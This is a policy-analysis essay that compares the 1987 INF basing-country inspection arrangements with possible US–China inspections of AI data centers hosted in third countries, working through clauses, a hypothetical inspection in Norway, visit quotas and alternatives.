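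Scher and colleagues argue that a halt must extend to all countries, including third countries that host clusters, because otherwise the next-closest developer would carry on. They would offer reluctant governments security and access to AI infrastructure, and sanction those that still refused. The UAE would thus join the coalition and accept inspections as a member, much as host countries became parties to the CFE treaty. Unlike the CFE treaty, though, the coalition would have two dominant members and put far more pressure on everyone else.

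A serious weakness of the plan as a guide to hosts is that it relies on Washington and Beijing being able to get nearly every government to join. The paper concedes that the political will to put the agreement in place doesn't yet exist, and that verification could leak sensitive information. A host that wanted the economic benefits of a cluster but distrusted both powers would have good reason to bargain.

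Baker and colleagues focus on much larger operations that use thousands of high-end chips over several months. They treat chips in several places as one cluster if one organization controls them, so a company that split a training run between Iowa and Eemshaven would have to account for both sites together.

Their paper says less about who would let the inspectors in. It describes a government proving its compliance to a "Verifier", and notes that the government "could constrain private companies within its territory". This applies to an American data center in Iowa. The United States could also give orders to Google, as an American company, about its data center at Eemshaven, but that territory is Dutch. The paper explicitly leaves aside which organizations should verify compliance.

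Baker and colleagues discuss American chips in other countries in connection with export controls. In 2025 the United States restricted sales of high-end chips to more than a dozen countries. Baker and colleagues suggest that if the United States could verify how foreign buyers used the chips, it might be able to lift some broad bans and allow more sales. The United States would be the one checking the cluster under that arrangement, so China would still need its own agreement with the host country if it wanted to check on the Americans.

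The choice between the two thresholds would affect how many countries host inspectors. A limit of 16 H100-equivalents would cover universities and small companies, so almost every country would have something to inspect. If the limit were in the thousands, or in the hundreds of thousands that Baker and colleagues also consider, inspectors might need permission from only a few governments.

Other proposals define the problem more than they settle it for hosts. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) examines several possible agreements, in five families as described by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which led the work. The Initiative says that an ideal system would show one actor that another was following the rules while protecting both sides' most important secrets. IAPS, a think tank that contributed to the report, adds in a summary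 of the same title that the researchers deliberately made pessimistic technical and political assumptions. A cluster abroad involves at least one more actor, the host, which has its own laws and perhaps its own secrets.

An earlier paper, *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, sorts the methods by how much cooperation they need. Its "access-dependent" methods require approval from the country suspected of breaking the rules. If China suspected a violation at an American company's cluster in Johor, the suspected country would be the United States, but inspectors would also need approval from Malaysia, which wasn't under suspicion.

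Putting the duty on the developer might avoid some visits. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty that would require audits of models, information security and company governance once development passed a computing threshold. A network of government AI safety institutes would oversee the audits. Auditors could examine a model at OpenAI's offices in San Francisco even if OpenAI had trained it in Abu Dhabi. But that wouldn't show whether the company had used the rest of the Abu Dhabi chips for something else.

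*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines which of the International Atomic Energy Agency's methods could help with AI. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the agency's safeguards cover a country's peaceful nuclear activities on its territory, under its jurisdiction or "under its control anywhere". An AI treaty could borrow that last phrase to make the United States answerable for clusters abroad. The treaty's lawyers would then have to decide whether the United States controls Google's chips, or chips that G42 owns and OpenAI rents.

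Interest in verification now extends beyond specialists. A brief by the United Nations' Scientific Advisory Board, summarized in CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI*, defines AI verification as the ability to confirm independently how a system was trained, what it can do and whether its safety tests were done properly. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* argues that governments should fund verification tools so that the two countries could slow AI development without having to trust each other.

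### Where diplomacy stands

The United States and China have started talking about AI risks, but they haven't announced any plan for inspections. After President Xi Jinping visited Washington in late September 2026, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. China's foreign ministry confirmed the talks and a channel for reporting AI incidents (Mint, *US-China AI hotline?*).

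The announcement didn't specify which incidents would justify using the channel, what information each side would share or when the channel would open, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek report on the White House text.

Experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected modest results. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely reason for an alert would be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. Both governments would first have to make their own companies report such incidents, and then agree on how serious an incident must be to justify an alert. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations said the September results might already be close to the most that US-China relations would allow.

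Host countries have no announced role in this. If an AI agent running in Johor attacked a Chinese hospital, Washington could use the channel to warn Beijing, while Malaysia would have to rely on its own contacts with both governments.

The dialogue had begun by 11 November, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quotes him as saying that the two countries also expected to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, but it was reporting public remarks. Sharing testing methods could eventually help inspectors, since both sides would need to agree on what a test result meant. But it does not give either country the right to test the other's models or enter a data center.

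No agreement in force appears to let Chinese or international inspectors into American AI clusters, at home or abroad. Some officials already have narrower powers to check on them. The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission request access to general-purpose AI models to evaluate them. American export officials carry out checks abroad, usually with the host's cooperation, to see whether buyers still have the goods and are using them as promised. Those checks matter in Malaysia, where Epoch AI found trade data consistent with more than $3 billion of chips having gone on to China in 2024 and 2025. An American official visiting a data center in Johor is mainly looking for missing chips, while a Chinese inspector would want to know what the remaining chips were doing.

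## Which parts of the arrangement would work for AI clusters, and which would not?

The Basing Country Agreement dealt mostly with getting a foreign team from its aircraft to the gate of a missile base, and those provisions would work about as well for a data center. It included little about what happened inside the base, where the American armed forces controlled nearly everything. The hardest problems in inspecting an AI cluster would arise inside the facility.

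Suppose the United States and China agreed to limit large training runs and to open their clusters, including those in third countries, to each other's inspectors. None of the main verification proposals seems to include a clause-by-clause assessment of how the 1987 agreement would work for such a deal. The judgments in the table are therefore inferences from the text of the 1987 agreement, as posted on the US Department of Defense's website.

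| Clause | What would carry over | What would need changing |
|---|---|---|
| Prior consent | Hosts approve all visits in advance, within fixed limits | Consent covers any cluster above a certain size instead of a list of sites |
| One joint host text | The same procedure in every country | Each host's consent takes effect separately |
| Home-state responsibility | Washington answers to Beijing for American clusters | The treaty has to define an American cluster |
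| Immunities | Nearly all of them | China accepts liability for theft, and hosts can reject more people |
| Equipment checks | The host and the United States examine devices together | They test the devices long before the visit |
| Standing clearances | All of them | Nothing important |
| Hosts' veto over amendments | A veto over new access and new duties | Technical updates take effect unless a host objects in time |
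| Fixed term of 13 years | An end date | A shorter term, with renewals |

### Why some clauses would need changing

Prior consent is the part most worth keeping, because a host that considered each visit separately could delay the inspectors until there was nothing left to find. But the hosts of 1987 knew which sites they were opening, and no new ones could be added, whereas a list of clusters would grow. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Narvik Norway* projects that a site under construction in northern Norway will hold about 265,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2026. A host would therefore have to agree in advance to visits to clusters not yet built. In return, it would probably want to keep the INF rule that no more than half of a year's short-notice visits could take place in one host country.

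The joint text suited five NATO allies whose ministers already met several times a year. Norway, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates have no similar regular meeting, and if all three had to approve the agreement before it took effect, the slowest would delay the others. They could still sign identical texts at different times.

Home-state responsibility is harder to transfer. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) explains that a data center's host country, the country where its operator is headquartered, and the country whose citizens' data it stores may all claim authority over it. A country may regulate its own companies abroad, so Washington could order an American operator to admit inspectors. Of the 775 data-center projects outside the United States that the paper examines, American companies operated only 18%, but these accounted for 48% of the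 total investment. If investment is a fair guide to computing capacity, Washington could reach about half of the capacity abroad through the operators. The true share could be higher, since the researchers couldn't identify an operator for 53% of the projects. Their data also stop in 2024, before the Gulf deals.

Whether a treaty covers the Narvik site would depend on how it defines an American cluster. Epoch AI thinks that Nscale, a British company, probably owns the chips there and that Microsoft will probably use them. A treaty limited to American-owned clusters would exclude the site. Extending it to clusters that American companies use would bring Narvik in, but Washington would then be responsible for machines that it couldn't order anyone to open to inspectors.

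The immunities could stay much as they were, though inspectors could do more damage under them. A Soviet officer who memorized the layout of Florennes left with some knowledge of one base, while an inspector who copied a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) would leave with the product itself, and expelling him wouldn't get it back. Companies would probably insist that China pay for any theft. Hosts would also want broader grounds for rejecting inspectors. Under the 1987 rule, a host could object only to people with a record of crime or expulsion, so Norway couldn't turn away an engineer from a rival AI company.

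The equipment clause required the host and the Americans to make sure that a device could not perform "functions unconnected with the inspection requirements of the Treaty". A tape measure would pass this test, but a laptop would not, because a general-purpose computer can perform almost any function. Harack and colleagues propose narrow-purpose verification hardware, which would fit the clause much better, but nobody could check a chip for hidden functions in an airport storeroom. The host, the United States and China would have to examine a sample of each device months before an inspection and keep the approved devices under seal.

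The main problem with the veto and the 13-year term is that AI changes too quickly for them. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) points out that AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months, so inspection rules would need continuous revision. The superpowers took 18 months after the INF Treaty came into force to settle the list of permitted equipment. With a 6-month cycle, an AI inspector's equipment would have been three cycles out of date by then. If any host could also block an update, the inspectors might never catch up. Hosts could keep a veto over changes that gave inspectors more access or gave the host more work, and have perhaps 60 days to object to other changes.

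A term of three to five years would suit the technology better than 13, but each renewal would give the hosts a new chance to bargain, on a date they could plan for. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) warns that host states may gain leverage over American decisions if much of the industry comes to depend on sites abroad, and that moving the sites would be expensive.

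### A Chinese request to visit a cluster in Norway

Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Norway* describes a site that could receive such a visit. CoreWeave, an American cloud company, owns the chips at Øvrebø, in southern Norway, and appears to lease the whole building from Bulk, a Norwegian company. Epoch AI estimates that the site holds about 51,000 H100-equivalents and lists OpenAI as the user, but marks this as speculative.

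The rest of the case is invented. Its treaty comes from *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), which describes a hypothetical US–China agreement that requires each country to declare any training run above a set amount of computation and let the other monitor it. In this scenario, Norway has signed a host agreement with Washington that copies the 1987 text, and has exchanged notes with Beijing.

On Monday, Beijing tells Washington that ten inspectors will land in Oslo the next day. Norway approves the flight within 90 minutes, using the standing clearance number. On Tuesday afternoon, the team names Øvrebø, about four hours away by road, as the site it will inspect. The old clauses cover every step so far.

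The inspectors have to arrive within nine hours of naming the site. In nine hours, the cluster could do about 1.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations at half its peak speed, which is more than Scher and colleagues would allow for an entire training run. The INF freeze stopped launchers from leaving a base before the inspectors arrived. A freeze at Øvrebø would have to stop CoreWeave from deleting its records of what the chips had done, and nobody at the airport could tell whether the company had complied.

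The 1987 text might not get inspectors into a privately owned data center, because it requires Norway only to bring the team to the gate. The two companies there, CoreWeave and Bulk, have made no commitments to Beijing. Washington can order CoreWeave to open its racks, but it can't give orders to Bulk, which may control the gate and the power supply. The law Britain passed in 1991 for the CFE treaty gave inspectors a right to enter private property. Norway would need a similar law, or it would have to rely on Bulk's goodwill or a clause in the lease.

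A forced inspection might also lead to a claim for compensation. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm, notes that investment treaties sometimes let a foreign investor sue the host state directly over measures that harmed its investment, and that leases and loans may count as investments. If a treaty applied, a company would have a weak case over one day of disruption, but a better one if it lost its main customer because Chinese officers had been near the customer's models.

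Once inside, the inspectors can count the chips. There are probably about 22,000, since Epoch AI thinks the site uses Nvidia B200s, each of which does the work of a little over two H100s. Checking every chip in 24 hours would require each inspector to finish one every 39 seconds without a break, so it would be more sensible to check a sample. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests limiting inspections to randomly chosen chips or racks, to see whether anyone has tampered with their remote monitoring. If someone had tampered with 1% of the chips, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them, but if they had tampered with only 20 chips, the sample would miss them all about three times in four.

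**Other customers' data.** The count measures only the cluster's capacity, so the team also asks for six weeks of job records to find out what the cluster has done. Some of these records name customers who have nothing to do with the treaty. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which also applies in Norway, makes a foreign authority's demand for personal data enforceable only if it rests on an international agreement. The notes Norway exchanged with Beijing might qualify, but sending the data to China would still need a separate legal basis.

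The 1987 agreement exempted inspectors from the host's laws on arrest and customs duties, but its drafters had no reason to include an exception for data. Unless Norway and the United States add one, CoreWeave may have to withhold records that the United States has promised to show. This seems fixable, because inspectors mostly need to know how many chips worked together and for how long, and the company could supply that without names.

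**Trade secrets.** The INF size rule kept inspectors out of filing cabinets. A similar rule wouldn't help at Øvrebø, where the evidence and the secrets may be in the same records. Daley lists what a monitor could learn while checking a training run, including where a country's computing bottlenecks are and how a leading laboratory organizes its most valuable work. European trade-secret law allows disclosures that national law requires, so a Norwegian statute could protect CoreWeave from its customers' lawsuits, but the inspectors would still know what they had read.

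**Remote use.** The records show that one customer, working from abroad, used 8,000 chips for most of the six weeks. The work may have been a small training run that nobody had to declare, or part of a large one that also used chips in Texas. If the customer is American, Beijing can ask Washington for the rest of the records, but if it is a company in Singapore, which hasn't signed the arrangement, no participating government has a duty to provide them.

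The team hands over its factual report, in which the chip count matches the American declaration but a question about 8,000 chips remains. Beijing raises the question with Washington, which replies that Norwegian privacy law prevented CoreWeave from answering fully. Beijing points out that Washington accepted full responsibility for its clusters abroad. Norway is now the reason for the dispute, though it is entitled only to a briefing. Belgium avoided this position in 1988 by limiting its role to what happened outside the gate, but Norway can't do that because its law applies to the data inside.

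### How many sites could 20 visits reach?

In the INF Treaty's first three years, each side could make 20 short-notice visits a year. The table shows how far the same quota would go if inspectors never visited a site twice in one year. The figure for Soviet sites is from Richter, the one for AI sites is from Epoch AI, and the one for cloud regions is from an Oxford count in ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*.

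| Sites | Number | Share reached by 20 visits |
|---|---|---|
| American INF sites, 1988 | 31 | 65% |
| Soviet INF sites, 1988 | 130 | 15% |
| AI data centers in Epoch AI's directory | 99 | 20% |
| AI data centers worldwide, scaled up from the directory | About 220 | 9% |
| Cloud regions with AI chips | 132 | 15% |

The scaled-up figure is rough. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that the directory covers 45% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a range of 30% to 78%. If the missing capacity were in sites of the same average size, there would be 127 to 330 sites in all. The missing sites are probably smaller, so there may well be more. The last row is also too generous, because a cloud region is a group of data centers and one team couldn't inspect all of them in a day.

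China would need 64 visits a year to reach 65% of the 99 sites each year. With only 20 visits a year, a site picked at random would have an even chance of going three years without one. For an American INF site, the chance of going that long without a visit would have been under 5%.

A small number of visits could still be useful. American inspectors had the same 20 visits for 130 Soviet sites, and the United States accepted that. Clusters also differ enormously in size. The five largest in Epoch AI's directory have 28% of its total power capacity, so inspectors who chose sites by size could check a good deal of it in a few visits. Host countries might then see few inspectors, because all five are in the United States.

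The bigger weakness is that a forbidden training run may be over before the inspectors arrive, whereas a hidden missile takes up space all year. More visits would help only if the chips also kept reliable records between visits.

### Where missiles and chips differ

The INF Treaty reduced the number of permitted missiles of the types it covered to zero, after which any such missile was a violation. Chips are just as easy to count, but they would stay in use, and the count doesn't show what they are used for. Andersson Sundén and colleagues contrast chips with sarin, a nerve gas that has no civilian use, because a cluster can train both medical models and cyberweapons. They argue that inspectors would have to judge whether a capability was dangerous, which some earlier inspection systems did not require.

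An agreement could avoid part of this by limiting computation instead of danger. Daley thinks monitoring training computation is defensible for now, because a large run needs chips, power and coordination and leaves evidence before the model is finished. But he says this measure can't last, because developers keep getting more out of the same amount of computation, and reasoning models can gain new abilities by computing longer during use, without a new training run.

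Arms control has also worked for weapons that countries kept. Scher and colleagues note that verification of START I, the 1991 treaty that reduced long-range nuclear weapons without abolishing them, included hundreds of on-site inspections in its first few years. So although INF is a weak comparison on this point, arms control in general is a better one.

The difference in the hosts' motives seems more serious, though this is an inference from the INF record. The five governments of 1987 were American allies that had publicly endorsed the treaty, and the inspections came with the removal of weapons that many of their citizens disliked. A country hosting an AI cluster would have to admit inspectors, and would then either keep the cluster or lose it because of what they found. A government that had spent billions to attract a data center might reasonably see no benefit in either outcome. Norway,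 as a NATO member with a small share of the industry, might agree in order to please Washington. The United Arab Emirates would probably ask for something in return, such as guaranteed supplies of chips.

Some hosts also want computing capacity that no foreign government controls. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* reports that governments worldwide are investing heavily to avoid depending too much on foreign AI providers. According to interface, a European think tank, the EU plans 19 "AI factories" with up to 25,000 H100-equivalents each and five "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 each. Together they would have roughly a million, about as many as Epoch AI estimates for OpenAI's Abilene, Texas, site alone.

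A treaty between the United States and China wouldn't cover European-owned clusters, just as the INF Treaty didn't cover West Germany's own Pershing IA missiles. West Germany promised to scrap those missiles, but the EU is very unlikely to scrap its new data centers to help a treaty between two other powers. If American and Chinese developers faced strict limits at home, they would have more reason to use European data centers, which would make the limits less effective.

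European policy might make inspections a little easier. According to Tech Policy Press' *Which AI Sovereignty Are You Buying*, the EU's Cloud and AI Development Act aims to keep non-European providers from running cloud services for sensitive work. If European governments moved their sensitive data out of American clusters, they would have less to fear from Chinese inspectors there.

Private ownership matters less than it first seems, because Washington could make access for inspectors a condition of the export licenses needed to send advanced chips to many countries. The American companies that own most of the world's AI computing capacity need these licenses, though they don't take orders as an air force base commander does. The condition would also bind foreign owners such as G42 and deal with part of the Narvik problem. The United States had no comparable hold over the Belgian owner of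 the repair plant at Gosselies.

### How far to trust the comparison

Daley makes the best case against relying on the comparison. He accepts that arms control offers useful methods but calls the analogy "methodological, not strategic". Some nuclear agreements worked partly because both sides accepted rough equality and knew that neither could escape retaliation. If a country believes that the first to build very advanced AI will stay ahead for good, it has little reason to tell its rival what it is doing, and inspection rules can't create a shared interest in restraint.

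He also argues that better monitoring could make agreement harder. A country that fears spying restricts access, which leaves doubts about cheating. Opponents at home use those doubts to demand stricter checks, which revive the fear of spying. AI speeds up this cycle because it can extract more from the same data, so a country must consider what a rival's future systems might learn from today's records. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Neither number had a scientific basis, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that would have required inspectors.

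Supporters can answer that verification only has to be good enough for the agreement at hand. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, concede that many of the ideal technical tools don't exist yet, but argue that more access, such as physical inspections of data centers, can often take their place. Harack and colleagues think countries could verify rules on data-center AI within a few years if they made a serious effort. Large clusters are also hard to hide. Epoch AI uses public sources to find them, looking for cooling equipment, backup generators and electrical substations, and estimates that four out of five of its power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

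Supporters have shown that inspectors could get useful evidence from a cluster, and INF showed that governments could agree on how to let them in. But Daley is also right about motive. The superpowers accepted inspections because, by 1987, both had decided they would rather give up the missiles than keep them, whereas Washington and Beijing have made no similar decision about AI.

Daley's proposal for joint testing is a practical way to start. An international group of scientists spent two decades testing methods that later became part of the nuclear test ban's verification system, long before governments agreed on the ban. Daley proposes much shorter rounds of testing for AI. A cheap version would be a trial inspection of one willing company's cluster in a willing host country, much like the mock inspections OSIA ran in 1988. It would also quickly show whether the privacy problem at Øvrebø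 is as manageable as it appears.

### Alternatives to INF-style consent

Host countries could become full parties, as they did under the CFE treaty. Norway would then have its own seat in discussions of China's complaint about the missing records, and its own inspectors could visit clusters in China and the United States. The treaty would also cover European gigafactories and British-owned chips, so the parties would mostly not need to argue over what counts as American. However, negotiations would take longer, and many more governments could obstruct them. For a first agreement on a few large clusters, INF-style consent would probably be quicker.

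A treaty with many members would probably need an international inspectorate. Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied 99 verification arrangements from past treaties. The parties' own inspectors did the work in 95% of the arrangements from two-party treaties, while international bodies did it in 47% of those from treaties with more members. They conclude that AI needs a new inspectorate and that two-party exchanges won't be enough. *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026) uses the same data but recommends starting with two-party oversight while governments prepare an inspectorate for later. The data can't show which approach is better, because they cover what governments chose and not how well it worked. Several of the 99 arrangements also come from the same treaties.

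Host countries such as Norway would find it much easier to admit an international civil servant from an inspectorate than a Chinese officer. But the inspectorate would struggle to hire. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

International bodies might also hesitate to use their strongest powers. According to Chennery and colleagues, these bodies handle 9 of the 13 arrangements for checking a suspected violation. But Baker and colleagues note that no country has ever used the Chemical Weapons Convention's right to a challenge inspection. Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose letting unusual computing activity trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to accuse another. This would help if the triggers were accurate,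 but false alarms would subject companies to repeated, pointless visits, and governments would soon ask for exemptions.

Remote monitoring would remove most of the need for visits. Andersson Sundén and colleagues want it to be the main method, using data on electricity, chip exports and cloud services, with inspectors as a backup. It suits the technology better than 20 visits a year because it also covers the days between visits. The host would still have to consent, since someone has to install and check the devices. Data would also leave Norway every day instead of once, so the privacy questions would become permanent.

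Monitoring from outside would also need a clause that the Basing Country Agreement lacked. The INF Treaty forbade the superpowers to interfere with each other's satellites or to hide missiles from those satellites, but the host countries made no such promise. In the data behind Andersson Sundén and colleagues' study, all ten bans on interference and all seven on concealment are in two-party treaties. A country hosting an AI cluster should probably promise, for example, not to help a company disguise its cooling equipment. Some standard Amazon data centers already have no obvious fans outside.

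The United States and China could also keep their large clusters on their own territory. That would avoid nearly every problem in the Øvrebø case, since Washington could order the owner, the landlord and the customer to cooperate. Scher and colleagues' draft would do part of this by gathering chips into declared facilities. They think this would be easy to verify for large sites because intelligence agencies probably know where these are. The United States also has its own reasons to keep clusters at home. Brookings cites the drone strikes that damaged three Amazon data centers in the Middle East in March 2026, and foreign laws that can force a company to disclose data.

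The United States already has trouble finding enough electricity and public support for new data centers at home, and Brookings notes that services that answer users in real time work better when they are close to those users. American companies would therefore want to keep some clusters abroad. A rule could allow clusters that only serve users and ban those that train large models, though many chips can do both. China would then want to check that the foreign sites were as small, or as harmless, as the United States claimed. It would need the host countries' permission to do so, just as Soviet inspectors needed Dutch permission to visit the empty base at Woensdrecht.
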